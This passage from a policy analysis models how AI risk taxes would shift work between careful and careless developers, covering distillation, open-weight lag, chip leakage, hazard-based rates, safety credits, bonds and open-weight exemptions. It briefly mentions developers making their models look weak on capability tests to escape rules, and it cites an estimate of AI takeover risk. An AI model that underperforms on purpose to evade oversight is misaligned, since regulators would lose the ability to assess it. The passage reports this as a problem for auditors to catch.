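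The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of Chinese developers' strategy in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of its dates don't fit, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

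In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3. The two launches were 37 days apart. He says distillation mainly provides examples for an early stage of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a useful one). A great deal of reinforcement learning follows, and distillation matters less as that later stage grows. He also says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, which suggests that followers could keep benefiting from distilling existing models for some time after the leaders slowed down.

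Benchmarks can't settle the argument, because a high score doesn't show whether a laboratory copied an ability or developed it. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, scored 73% on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80%. But a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. Considering a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

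If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of three, losing it entirely would set a follower with the same chips back about 13 months, since better methods have halved compute needs about every eight months. A tax wouldn't take distillation away, though, because followers could still distil every model the leaders had already released.

A tax that raises the leaders' prices could also change how much followers distil. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a rival that buys outputs from a leader, trains on them and competes for its customers. When the leader's price is low, raising it leads the rival to distil more, because the rival earns enough extra from a good model to outweigh the extra cost of the outputs. Above a certain price, the rival distils less, because it can win customers with a worse but cheaper model. A 3% tax would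 probably have little effect either way, especially since the security agencies say that Chinese companies share premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking.

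| What the test covers | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
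| General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, American models only (Amazon Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Open-weight models look closest to the leaders on well-known tests, which developers can train for, and further behind on private tests and hacking. The hacking figure is more relevant to a risk tax than a general score. It also agrees with the low end of an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in May put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). The true lag may be longer on every test, because laboratories can have better unreleased models.

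These figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, while a forward-looking lag measures how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July, but projected that Chinese models would need about 8.6 to 11 months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

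That projection may have been too pessimistic about the followers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview. The model beat Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 only slightly below Mythos Preview. But the two analysts use different indexes, so Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview can be compared only roughly.

### How long catching up would take

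*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, so its progress slows.

Let *σ* be the share of the follower's speed that came from copying while it was keeping pace with the leader. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, the catch-up time is

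$$T = \text{lag} \times \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sigma}$$

The AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lag and a one-year catch-up time imply that about 80% of the follower's speed comes from copying. The share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag. These figures are only as reliable as the estimates, and Lambert's account of distillation suggests a lower share.

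A tax would slow the leaders rather than stop them. In the same model, the follower then gradually slows to the leader's new speed, because the gap narrows and leaves less to copy. The table assumes a six-month lag and a leader that slows by 10%.

| Share of follower's speed from copying | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Follower's slowdown one year after the leader slows by 10% | Slowdown at which the follower eventually overtakes |
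|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 months | 4% | More than 25% |
| 50% | 8 months | 6% | More than 50% |
| 80% | 12 months | 8% | More than 80% |

The follower might buy as much compute and employ as many researchers as before, but it would make less progress with them. Counting its compute and researchers would show no leakage and would not capture the slower progress.

### Chips and staff that taxed laboratories give up

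If a tax leads the leaders to buy fewer chips, the price of chips may fall and other buyers may take more. Suppose that for each 1% fall in the price, other buyers take *b* more chips and manufacturers make *m* fewer. The price falls until these changes add up to the number of chips the taxed laboratories gave up, so other buyers take a share of

$$\frac{b}{b+m}$$

In the limiting case, the supply of chips is fixed and all of them stay in use, so *m* is zero and every chip a taxed laboratory gives up goes to another user.

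The market in 2026 is close to this case. Memory is scarce, and so is capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. A small drop in orders from one laboratory would probably move other buyers up the queue, perhaps without lowering the price. But supply isn't completely fixed, because memory makers can sell some of their output to phone and computer makers instead.

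The chips that taxed laboratories give up may not go to frontier work. Suppose these laboratories give up 100,000 chips and would have used 60,000 of them for frontier work. If untaxed developers get 20,000 of the chips and use half for frontier work, the leakage rate is 10,000 divided by 60,000, or 17%. The tax then raises risk only if the hazard ratio, which compares the risk per chip of frontier work at untaxed developers with that at taxed laboratories, is above 6. If untaxed developers instead get 50,000 chips and use 40,000 for frontier work, the leakage rate is 67% and the break-even hazard ratio is 1.5.

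A tax on training might not make a laboratory give up any chips, because it could use them to serve more customers instead. The AI Futures Project describes this as the clearest way for companies to earn money from compute that pacing rules free up, and IFP suggests moving compute and talent from the riskiest research towards serving customers. If the laboratory cut its prices to fill the extra capacity, untaxed rivals might lose customers. A tax on electricity or chips would be more likely to make laboratories give chips up, because it costs the same whatever they use the chips for.

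American export limits keep many of the chips freed by a slowdown away from Chinese laboratories. Without those limits, the freed chips could greatly increase the laboratories' compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so gaining a tenth of Anthropic's compute would more than double what those two had.

Chinese laboratories get around some of these limits, however. On Lambert's podcast, he and Florian Brand said they thought the laboratories' use of smuggled chips and of chips in countries such as Malaysia had grown substantially over the previous six to nine months. Chinese laboratories also have fewer users to serve, so they can put more of their chips into research. Brand also said that the LongCat laboratory had very probably trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, whose supply an American tax would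 hardly affect.

Researchers can move more freely than chips, at least within a country, and they take knowledge of methods with them. A few dozen people could matter to a small developer. Brand estimates that research teams at Chinese laboratories have 200 or 300 people. If taxed laboratories hired 100 fewer researchers and a start-up with a team that size hired 50 of them, the team would grow by about a fifth.

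Foreign laboratories would probably gain fewer people. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A modest hiring cut would leave most of that pay gap, though some researchers might go home if they couldn't find American jobs.

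### Which effect is larger for each developer

Extra chips and staff help an untaxed developer almost at once, while having less to copy hurts it gradually. The developer may therefore speed up before it slows down. If the leaders slow by a fraction *s* and the developer's own research speeds up by a fraction *g*, the model above implies that it stays faster than before for

$$\frac{\text{lag}}{\sigma}\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{g(1-\sigma)}{s}\right)$$

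The table applies this to a 10% slowdown and a six-month lag. The figures for the developer's own research and for copying are guesses. The last column shows how long the developer's models would stay better than they would have been without the tax.

| Developer | Gain in own research speed | Share of speed from copying | Faster than before for | Ahead of its no-tax path for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
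| Domestic start-up | 30% | 50% | 11 months | 27 months |
| Domestic open-weight publisher | 10% | 70% | 2 months | 5 months |
| Foreign laboratory | 3% | 80% | 2 weeks | 1 month |

A domestic start-up would probably gain for a year or two. It can rent chips the leaders free up and hire their former employees, and it depends little on distilling their models because contracts limit this. A start-up that relies on released weights and other models' outputs would gain less. Domestic open-weight publishers could be in either position because their resources differ. Amazon, for example, has far more money and chips of its own than a start-up such as Thinking Machines.

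A Chinese laboratory, including one that publishes its weights, would probably lose more from slower leaders than it gained in chips. If freed chips reached it easily through other countries and raised its research speed by 50% instead of 3%, it would stay ahead of its no-tax path for about 12 months instead of one. Enforcing the export rules could therefore matter more than the tax rate. Over several years, Chinese chip production also matters more. Epoch AI thinks the overall gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about later years.

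A smaller tax would shrink both effects. If it freed proportionally fewer chips and staff, the periods in the table would stay the same.

### Catching up without overtaking

A follower can get close to a leader by distilling or copying it, but needs its own innovations to pull ahead. Sen and colleagues assume in their model that a purely distilled AI system can't outperform its source. Real laboratories combine distillation with their own research, so they could overtake the leader if that research became fast enough.

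In the catch-up model, a follower eventually overtakes the slowed leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's. None of the three developers in the table comes close to that. The start-up would have to do research 80% faster than before, not 30%, and the foreign laboratory would have to do it four and a half times as fast. A tax could therefore help untaxed developers for a while and still leave the taxed laboratories at the frontier. But a narrower gap may increase the danger from misuse of the followers' models, because their precautions are often weaker.

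If all American work stopped, Chinese laboratories would take the lead after about a year, but then they would have nobody to copy. Since 80% of their earlier speed came from copying, they would advance the frontier at only a fifth of its former pace. American laboratories could also copy them, especially if the Chinese laboratories published their weights.

The AI Futures Project relies on the United States being able to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A government could lift a pause quickly, but it might need new legislation to repeal a tax. If chips were scarce, laboratories that had given theirs up might also have to wait behind other buyers to replace them.

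## Tax designs that change which developers are favoured

A government can choose who pays a tax and what they are taxed on, though not how rivals respond. In the earlier market with a careful firm (hazard 1, unit cost 2) and a careless one (hazard 3, unit cost 1), total risk is 12.33 with no tax, 12.67 if only the careful firm pays a tax of 1 per unit, and 11 if both pay. Extending the tax to the careless firm thus lowers risk by 1.67. Charging each firm according to its hazard instead lowers risk by only 1 more, to 10, unless the charge also makes the careless firm safer.

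### Collecting at the chip or data centre

Every developer needs chips, so a charge on chip use with no size exemption would cover start-ups, open-weight publishers and firms that train models for their own use. At 50 cents per chip-hour, a developer using 70 million chip-hours for a frontier run would owe $35 million on top of $140 million in rent. A developer whose run was a hundredth of that size would owe $350,000 on top of $1.4 million. The charge would add 25% to each developer's chip costs, so neither would gain a relative cost advantage.

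Chip-hours are also fairly easy to measure. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or for running models. They propose that these companies collect a tax on tokens to replace tax revenue lost to automation, but a risk tax could use the same records.

A carelessly designed tax would favour large companies. Faivre and Cen warn that if the tax is a percentage of the price of rented computing, large firms can avoid it by building their own data centres. They propose taxing all use, including a company's own, at a fixed amount per unit, since internal use has no sale price. A tax on buying chips would similarly favour established laboratories, because it would not apply to the chips they already own, while newcomers would have to pay it on the chips they have yet to buy.

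A chip charge also doesn't depend on how cautious a developer is. A laboratory that tests its models for months pays the same rate as one that doesn't, and so does a weather service that uses the same chips. The charge for a given capability also falls over time. Irwin and colleagues point out that a developer who halves the computing needed for the same output also halves its tax. Better methods have halved computing needs about every eight months, so the rate would have to double that often to keep the charge constant.

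The largest gap is foreign laboratories that use Chinese chips, which would still pay nothing.

### Taxing only the excess over a threshold

If a government wants to spare small developers, it can tax only the part of the base above a threshold, so that no company's bill jumps when it crosses the threshold. Suppose both firms in the example get their first unit tax-free. Each still pays 1 on its last unit, so the tax deters as much work as before. The firms still sell 2 and 3 units and total risk is still 11, but revenue falls from 5 to 3.

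This stops working when the threshold is high enough to exempt a whole developer. With a threshold of 3 units, the careless firm, which is the larger of the two, stops at exactly 3 and pays nothing. The careful firm expands to 2.5 units, and risk is 11.5. Risk is still lower than with no tax, but only because the larger firm is the careless one. If the two firms' hazards were swapped, the same tax would raise risk from 10.33 to 10.5.

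An excess-only tax removes the reason to stay just below a notch, but not the advantage of being small. It needs the same rules on affiliates as a notch, because a company could otherwise split in two and claim two allowances.

### Rates that rise with assessed risk

A tax that depends on hazard directly targets the selection effect. The table extends the example to several such taxes. A negative tax is a payment to the firm.

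| Design | Tax per unit, careful firm | Tax per unit, careless firm | Careful firm's output | Careless firm's output | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 12.33 |
| Uniform tax | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Careful firm's tax halved | 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 10.83 |
| 0.5 per unit of hazard | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 per unit of hazard, with a rebate of 1 per unit sold | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 11.33 |

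The tax of 0.5 per unit of hazard raises the same revenue as the uniform tax and results in the same total output of 5 units. Risk is lower only because the careful firm does 50% of the work instead of 40%.

It also gives the careless firm a reason to improve. If that firm could lower its hazard from 3 to 2 by spending 0.3 per unit, it would do so to save 0.5 in tax, and total risk would fall to 7.7. Under the uniform tax, the same change would save it no tax.

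The last row adapts a rule from carbon markets. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that many of these markets give companies free permits for each unit they produce, based on a benchmark for clean production, so that companies have less reason to move somewhere with laxer rules. The paper proposes a similar rule for AI's use of computing power. The last row applies the rule to hazard instead, with a benchmark of 2, so it charges the careless firm and pays the careful one. Total output stays at its untaxed level, so all of the fall in risk comes from the shift towards the careful firm. This would suit a government that worries more about losing work to foreign rivals than about the total amount of work.

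These tax designs all depend on someone measuring hazard. The AI Futures Project has described some of what this would require, though for a legal limit on risk rather than a tax. Under its proposal, several outside organisations would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the company's risk over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The risk has to be estimated in advance because it would be too late to measure it after an irreversible disaster.

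The group's illustrative limit is roughly a 1% chance of an AI takeover per company per month. If a takeover did $10 trillion of harm, a tax equal to the expected harm would charge a company at that limit $100 billion a month, which no developer could pay. Lowering the risk estimate by a tenth of a percentage point would save the company $10 billion a month. Even if the tax were set at a hundredth of the full rate, the same reduction would save $100 million a month, enough to fund a lot of lobbying.

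The AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors to call their AIs safe, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. It also worries that a government could use a subjective risk rating to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is less open to this abuse because it applies equally to every company and a breach is fairly easy to prove.

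In the example, the hazard-based tax tolerates moderate errors in the ratings. It does better than the uniform tax as long as the assessors rate the careless firm above 1.8, when its true hazard is 3. If the careless firm persuades the assessors to rate it 1, total risk is 11.67. If the careful firm is rated 3 because it reports every incident, and its secretive rival is rated 1, total risk rises to 12, which is hardly better than with no tax.

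How assessors are paid could reduce some of the pressure on them. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two incentives for private regulators of AI companies. One is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, which provides no income once companies behave safely. The other is a regular payment that the government takes back if it finds wrongdoing the regulator missed. The regular payment seems better suited to a tax that must last many years.

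### Credits for safety spending

A credit for safety spending doesn't require officials to estimate the chance of a disaster, but they still have to decide what counts as safety work, which is difficult. Under a 30% credit, a laboratory that relabels $200 million of capability work as safety work gains $60 million without doing anything differently, and it may spend some of that money on faster progress.

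The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, partly because companies know more about their own research and partly because most research probably mixes the two. It proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety and to publish, by default, the code and results from that compute. A company that used it for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would check that the work was published and wouldn't have to judge its purpose. A tax credit could also require publication by default.

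Requiring publication also has a drawback. If companies must publish everything, they may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant to the systems that matter. The group would approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to the auditors for others. It would first require companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety, low enough to do little damage if they misused all of it, and raise this to perhaps 25% once the rules worked. Even then, it assumes that the 25% spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research. A credit for safety spending would therefore partly subsidise frontier work even if every company followed the rules.

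Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety non-profits. A credit for donations might be the easiest kind to verify, because the company no longer decides how to use the compute.

Other people's responses can cancel some of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a laboratory that sells several competing businesses access to its AI, which each business can then train further for safety. As long as the businesses do some safety training, extra safety work by the laboratory leads them to cut theirs, and the finished products are no safer. In that case, only a subsidy to the businesses would make the products safer. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. Few customers would do their own research on preventing loss of control, so the laboratory's work would displace less of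 theirs. But Gan's laboratories offset some of the gain in another way, by racing faster when safety research became more productive.

The form of the credit also affects who benefits. If it can only reduce a tax bill, it is worth nothing to a start-up below the threshold. The government would have to pay it in cash for a small, careful developer to gain from it.

### Penalising careless work or rewarding careful work

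Models of AI races have only recently compared charging careless developers with paying careful ones. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied a race in which each team either takes safety precautions or skips them to move faster. A winner that skipped them may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

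If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster for a team that never takes precautions. Above 78%, teams choose safety without encouragement. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. Below 33%, the teams as a group do better by skipping precautions.

Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, or reward other safe teams by speeding them up. Either action also slowed the team taking it. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver substantially but had a much larger effect on the recipient. When the risk was below 33%, strong punishment also suppressed haste that was worth the risk, while rewards did not. The researchers conclude that rewards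 are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better once it is clearly high.

That conclusion needs adjusting for a risk tax, because in the model a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If it also hurt outsiders, haste would be worthwhile over a smaller range, and there would be less danger of punishing too much. Rewards also speed up the race. In the two-firm market, paying the careful firm 0.5 per unit increases total output and lowers risk from 12.33 to 12.17, while taxing the careless firm 0.5 reduces output and lowers risk to 11.5.

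Later research has focused more on how developers react to each other. Han and colleagues found that adding teams that copy their rival's last move made no difference to the results. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players responded more to a rival's unsafe moves than to a higher chance of a setback. To explain this, the researchers built a model with two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. The one that starts unsafe does best when the risk is intermediate and players reliably adopt the strategy with the highest payoff. If laboratories behave similarly, a penalty aimed at the first developer to cut corners might do more than a higher penalty for everyone, though nobody has tested this.

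### Charging foreign models sold at home

A domestic tax can put domestic developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones in the home market. A government can remove that disadvantage by charging foreign models the same amount on each sale to its residents. If the careless firm in the example were foreign and sold only in the taxing country, this charge would lower risk from 12.67 to 11.

However, most AI developers sell in many countries. An American lab taxed on its training would still compete in India or Brazil with a Chinese lab that paid no AI risk tax on its sales there. The American government could refund the tax on exports, but then the lab would have less reason to cut back on the taxed training.

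Charging foreign models by risk also requires information that their developers have no obligation to provide. For a similar problem in counting tokens, Irwin and colleagues suggest that the government apply a standard rate for that type of model when auditors can't verify a company's figures. A risk tax could assign a high standard rate to any laboratory that refused an assessment, which would give a careful foreign laboratory a reason to agree to one. A careless laboratory could still refuse and pay the standard rate, so that rate would have to be at least as high as the one it would get after an honest assessment.

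The main political risk is retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, which American companies dominate, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that countries act in groups, as the European Union did with its privacy law. Even a group would have little leverage over a laboratory that releases its model weights for free.

### Bonds, insurance and licence fees

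A bond or compulsory insurance is aimed at developers too poor to pay for the harm they might do. Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest a version in which a company pays a deposit and gets it back with interest after a set period if its model has caused no safety problems. Officials would then judge past harm instead of predicting it, which is easier, but they would still have to trace the harm to a particular model.

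A deposit can favour wealthy developers more than careful ones. Suppose each developer must deposit $1 billion for three years and the government pays 4% interest a year. A large company that borrows at 4% loses nothing on the interest, while a start-up that borrows at 12% loses $240 million. If a careful developer has a 2% chance of forfeiting the deposit and a careless one has a 6% chance, being careful reduces the expected loss by only $40 million, so a careless large company would still expect to lose less than a careful start-up.

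| Developer | Net cost of borrowing | Expected forfeit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and careful | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Large and careless | $0 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Small and careful | $240 million | $20 million | $260 million |
| Small and careless | $240 million | $60 million | $300 million |

The small careful developer pays more than four times as much as the large careless one. Insurance would do better because, if each insurer charged exactly the expected loss, both careful developers would pay $20 million and both careless ones $60 million, whatever their size. The bond rule for Texas drillers worked partly this way.

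However, insurers of oil wells had decades of accidents to learn from, while an insurer of frontier AI would have very few and might charge small companies more just because they are small. No insurer could cover a multi-trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the part of the risk above the policy limit would not affect the premium or the developer's choices. Open-weight models raise a further problem with deposits, because people can keep using a model long after the government has returned the money.

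A flat licence fee requires the least measurement of these designs, but it is the worst at favouring careful developers. In Tsoy's model, customers use a laboratory's AI model less when they are charged per token, but a fixed subscription doesn't change how much they use it. A licence fee similarly doesn't affect how much frontier work a developer does, as long as the developer stays.

In the two-firm market, the careful firm earns a profit of 5.4 and the careless firm earns 11.1. A flat fee of 5 takes money from both firms without changing their output. A fee of 6 drives out the careful firm, and the careless one expands from 3.33 to 4.5 units. Total risk then rises to 13.5, which is worse than taxing the careful firm alone. The fee would drive out the careless firm instead if the careful firm were the more profitable one, but the design doesn't ensure that it is.

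A small fee could still help fund the other designs. Faivre and Cen note that fees on tobacco companies help fund their American regulator. They also report that Congress set aside at most $10 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in the 2026 fiscal year. If ten frontier developers each paid $10 million a year, the centre could have ten times as much to spend on assessing risk, and the fee would be too small to drive any of them out.

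### Whether to exempt open-weight models

Some advocates of AI taxes would exempt open models. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, with exemptions for open-source models and models run on people's own devices. He proposed the exemptions to limit the burden on innovation.

Open-weight models are also hard to tax in practice. A publisher of open weights may earn nothing when others use its model, and the users may be in other countries. Taxing people who run a model at home would require officials to monitor private computers. Irwin and colleagues want to tax companies that run open models on their own equipment, and suggest an international register of advanced chips, which doesn't exist yet.

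Others value openness because it spreads power. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a handful of companies with the most computing power could end up beyond the control of any government. A tax that pushed open developers out would leave those companies with even less competition. Moonshot argues that open weights also help organisations look for flaws in their own software.

Gan argues that openness could reduce racing. If every laboratory published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead by working faster. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. In Gan's model, the laboratories then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real releases come late, laboratories keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what others publish. Releasing a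 model's weights also reveals much less than publishing the research behind it, so the result supports a tax exemption for published research more strongly than one for open weights.

Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models as an option for a tax on harms that come from the pursuit of profit. The main reply is that a risk tax should depend on harm rather than income, since a model that helps someone attack a hospital does the same damage whether or not its developer made money. Faivre and Cen favour charging at the production stage when the harm can't be reversed, as with released weights. A tax on training would do this.

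Exempting open models would also encourage developers to publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. If the tax on a training run is $35 million, a laboratory that expects to earn less than that from keeping its model closed does better by releasing it. The market leaders would still keep their best models closed, since they earn billions from them, but a laboratory with a strong model and few customers might release its weights to avoid the tax.

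Putting the whole burden on businesses that adapt an open model could also lead the model's original developer to do less safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that makes a technology somewhat safe and a specialist that then adapts it and can make it safer. In its model, a weak safety rule that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule, because the general developer leaves the work to the specialist. Tsoy, who models competition and bargaining between the companies in more detail, finds no such effect. Whether it occurs therefore depends on how the companies divide the costs and gains.

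A tax on use can at least cover companies that host open models for others. Judging by Digital Policy Alert's summary, Casar's bill may do this. Suppose again that a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, an open one costs $1, and 25% of customers choose the open one. A tax of 50 cents on the closed model alone raises the open model's share to 26.4%. If hosts pay the 50 cents too, the price gap is still $9 and the share stays at 25%, although the open model becomes 50% more expensive. A tax set as a percentage of the price would slightly increase the open model's advantage.

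A compromise is to tax training above a high cutoff, whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and to exempt models that add little to what anyone can already download. This would spare most universities and small open projects, whose models are far behind. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every kind of training would discourage businesses from adapting models to their own needs, and a high cutoff also avoids this.

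The exemption would require officials to measure what a model can do, which would give developers a reason to make their models look weak. The AI Futures Project expects this problem with any rule based on capability. It thinks auditors could probably catch the deception by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review how the company trained it.

None of this helps with a foreign publisher whose model people download and run themselves. If a tax stopped an American company from releasing an open model and users switched to a Chinese one, the hazard ratio would probably be closer to 1 than when open work replaces closed work. The tax would then raise risk only if foreign publishers replaced nearly all of the lost work. They might, because one free model can serve any number of users, but gaining those users would not by itself bring a foreign publisher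 much money for further training.

### A tax or a rule for everyone

Even under a well-designed tax, a developer can pay and continue as before. In the two-firm market, the tax of 0.5 per unit of hazard leaves the careless firm with half the work, because its low costs make up for its higher tax. Investors who expect enormous returns from a frontier laboratory might cover its tax for years. Faivre and Cen list among the drawbacks of taxing AI that a company may treat the tax as a fee rather than a reason to change.

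If a binding quantity rule instead made both firms cut their output by 19%, total risk would fall to 10, the same as under the hazard-based tax, but the careful firm would still do 41% of the work, rather than the 50% it would do under the tax. Gan's common rule is a similar limit, which holds every laboratory to the same share of compute for research. It keeps careful laboratories from falling behind but doesn't help them pull ahead, so a careless developer that leads when the rule begins will probably still lead when it ends.

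A safety standard would shift more of the work towards careful developers than either of these. If the law capped hazard at 1 and the careless firm could comply by spending 1 more per unit, the two firms would have equal costs and do equal amounts of work, and total risk would be 5.33. If the careless firm couldn't comply, it would have to leave, and the careful firm would do all the work, with a total risk of 4. A tax would produce the same division only if it were high enough to make carelessness unprofitable. Officials would have to measure hazard under a standard or a tax.

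Careful developers have to be able to meet the standard. Tsoy finds that a safety requirement below what companies would do anyway has no effect, while a very strict one can make a laboratory leave the market. If no domestic laboratory could meet the standard, the work would go to foreign ones, just as it would under a very high tax.
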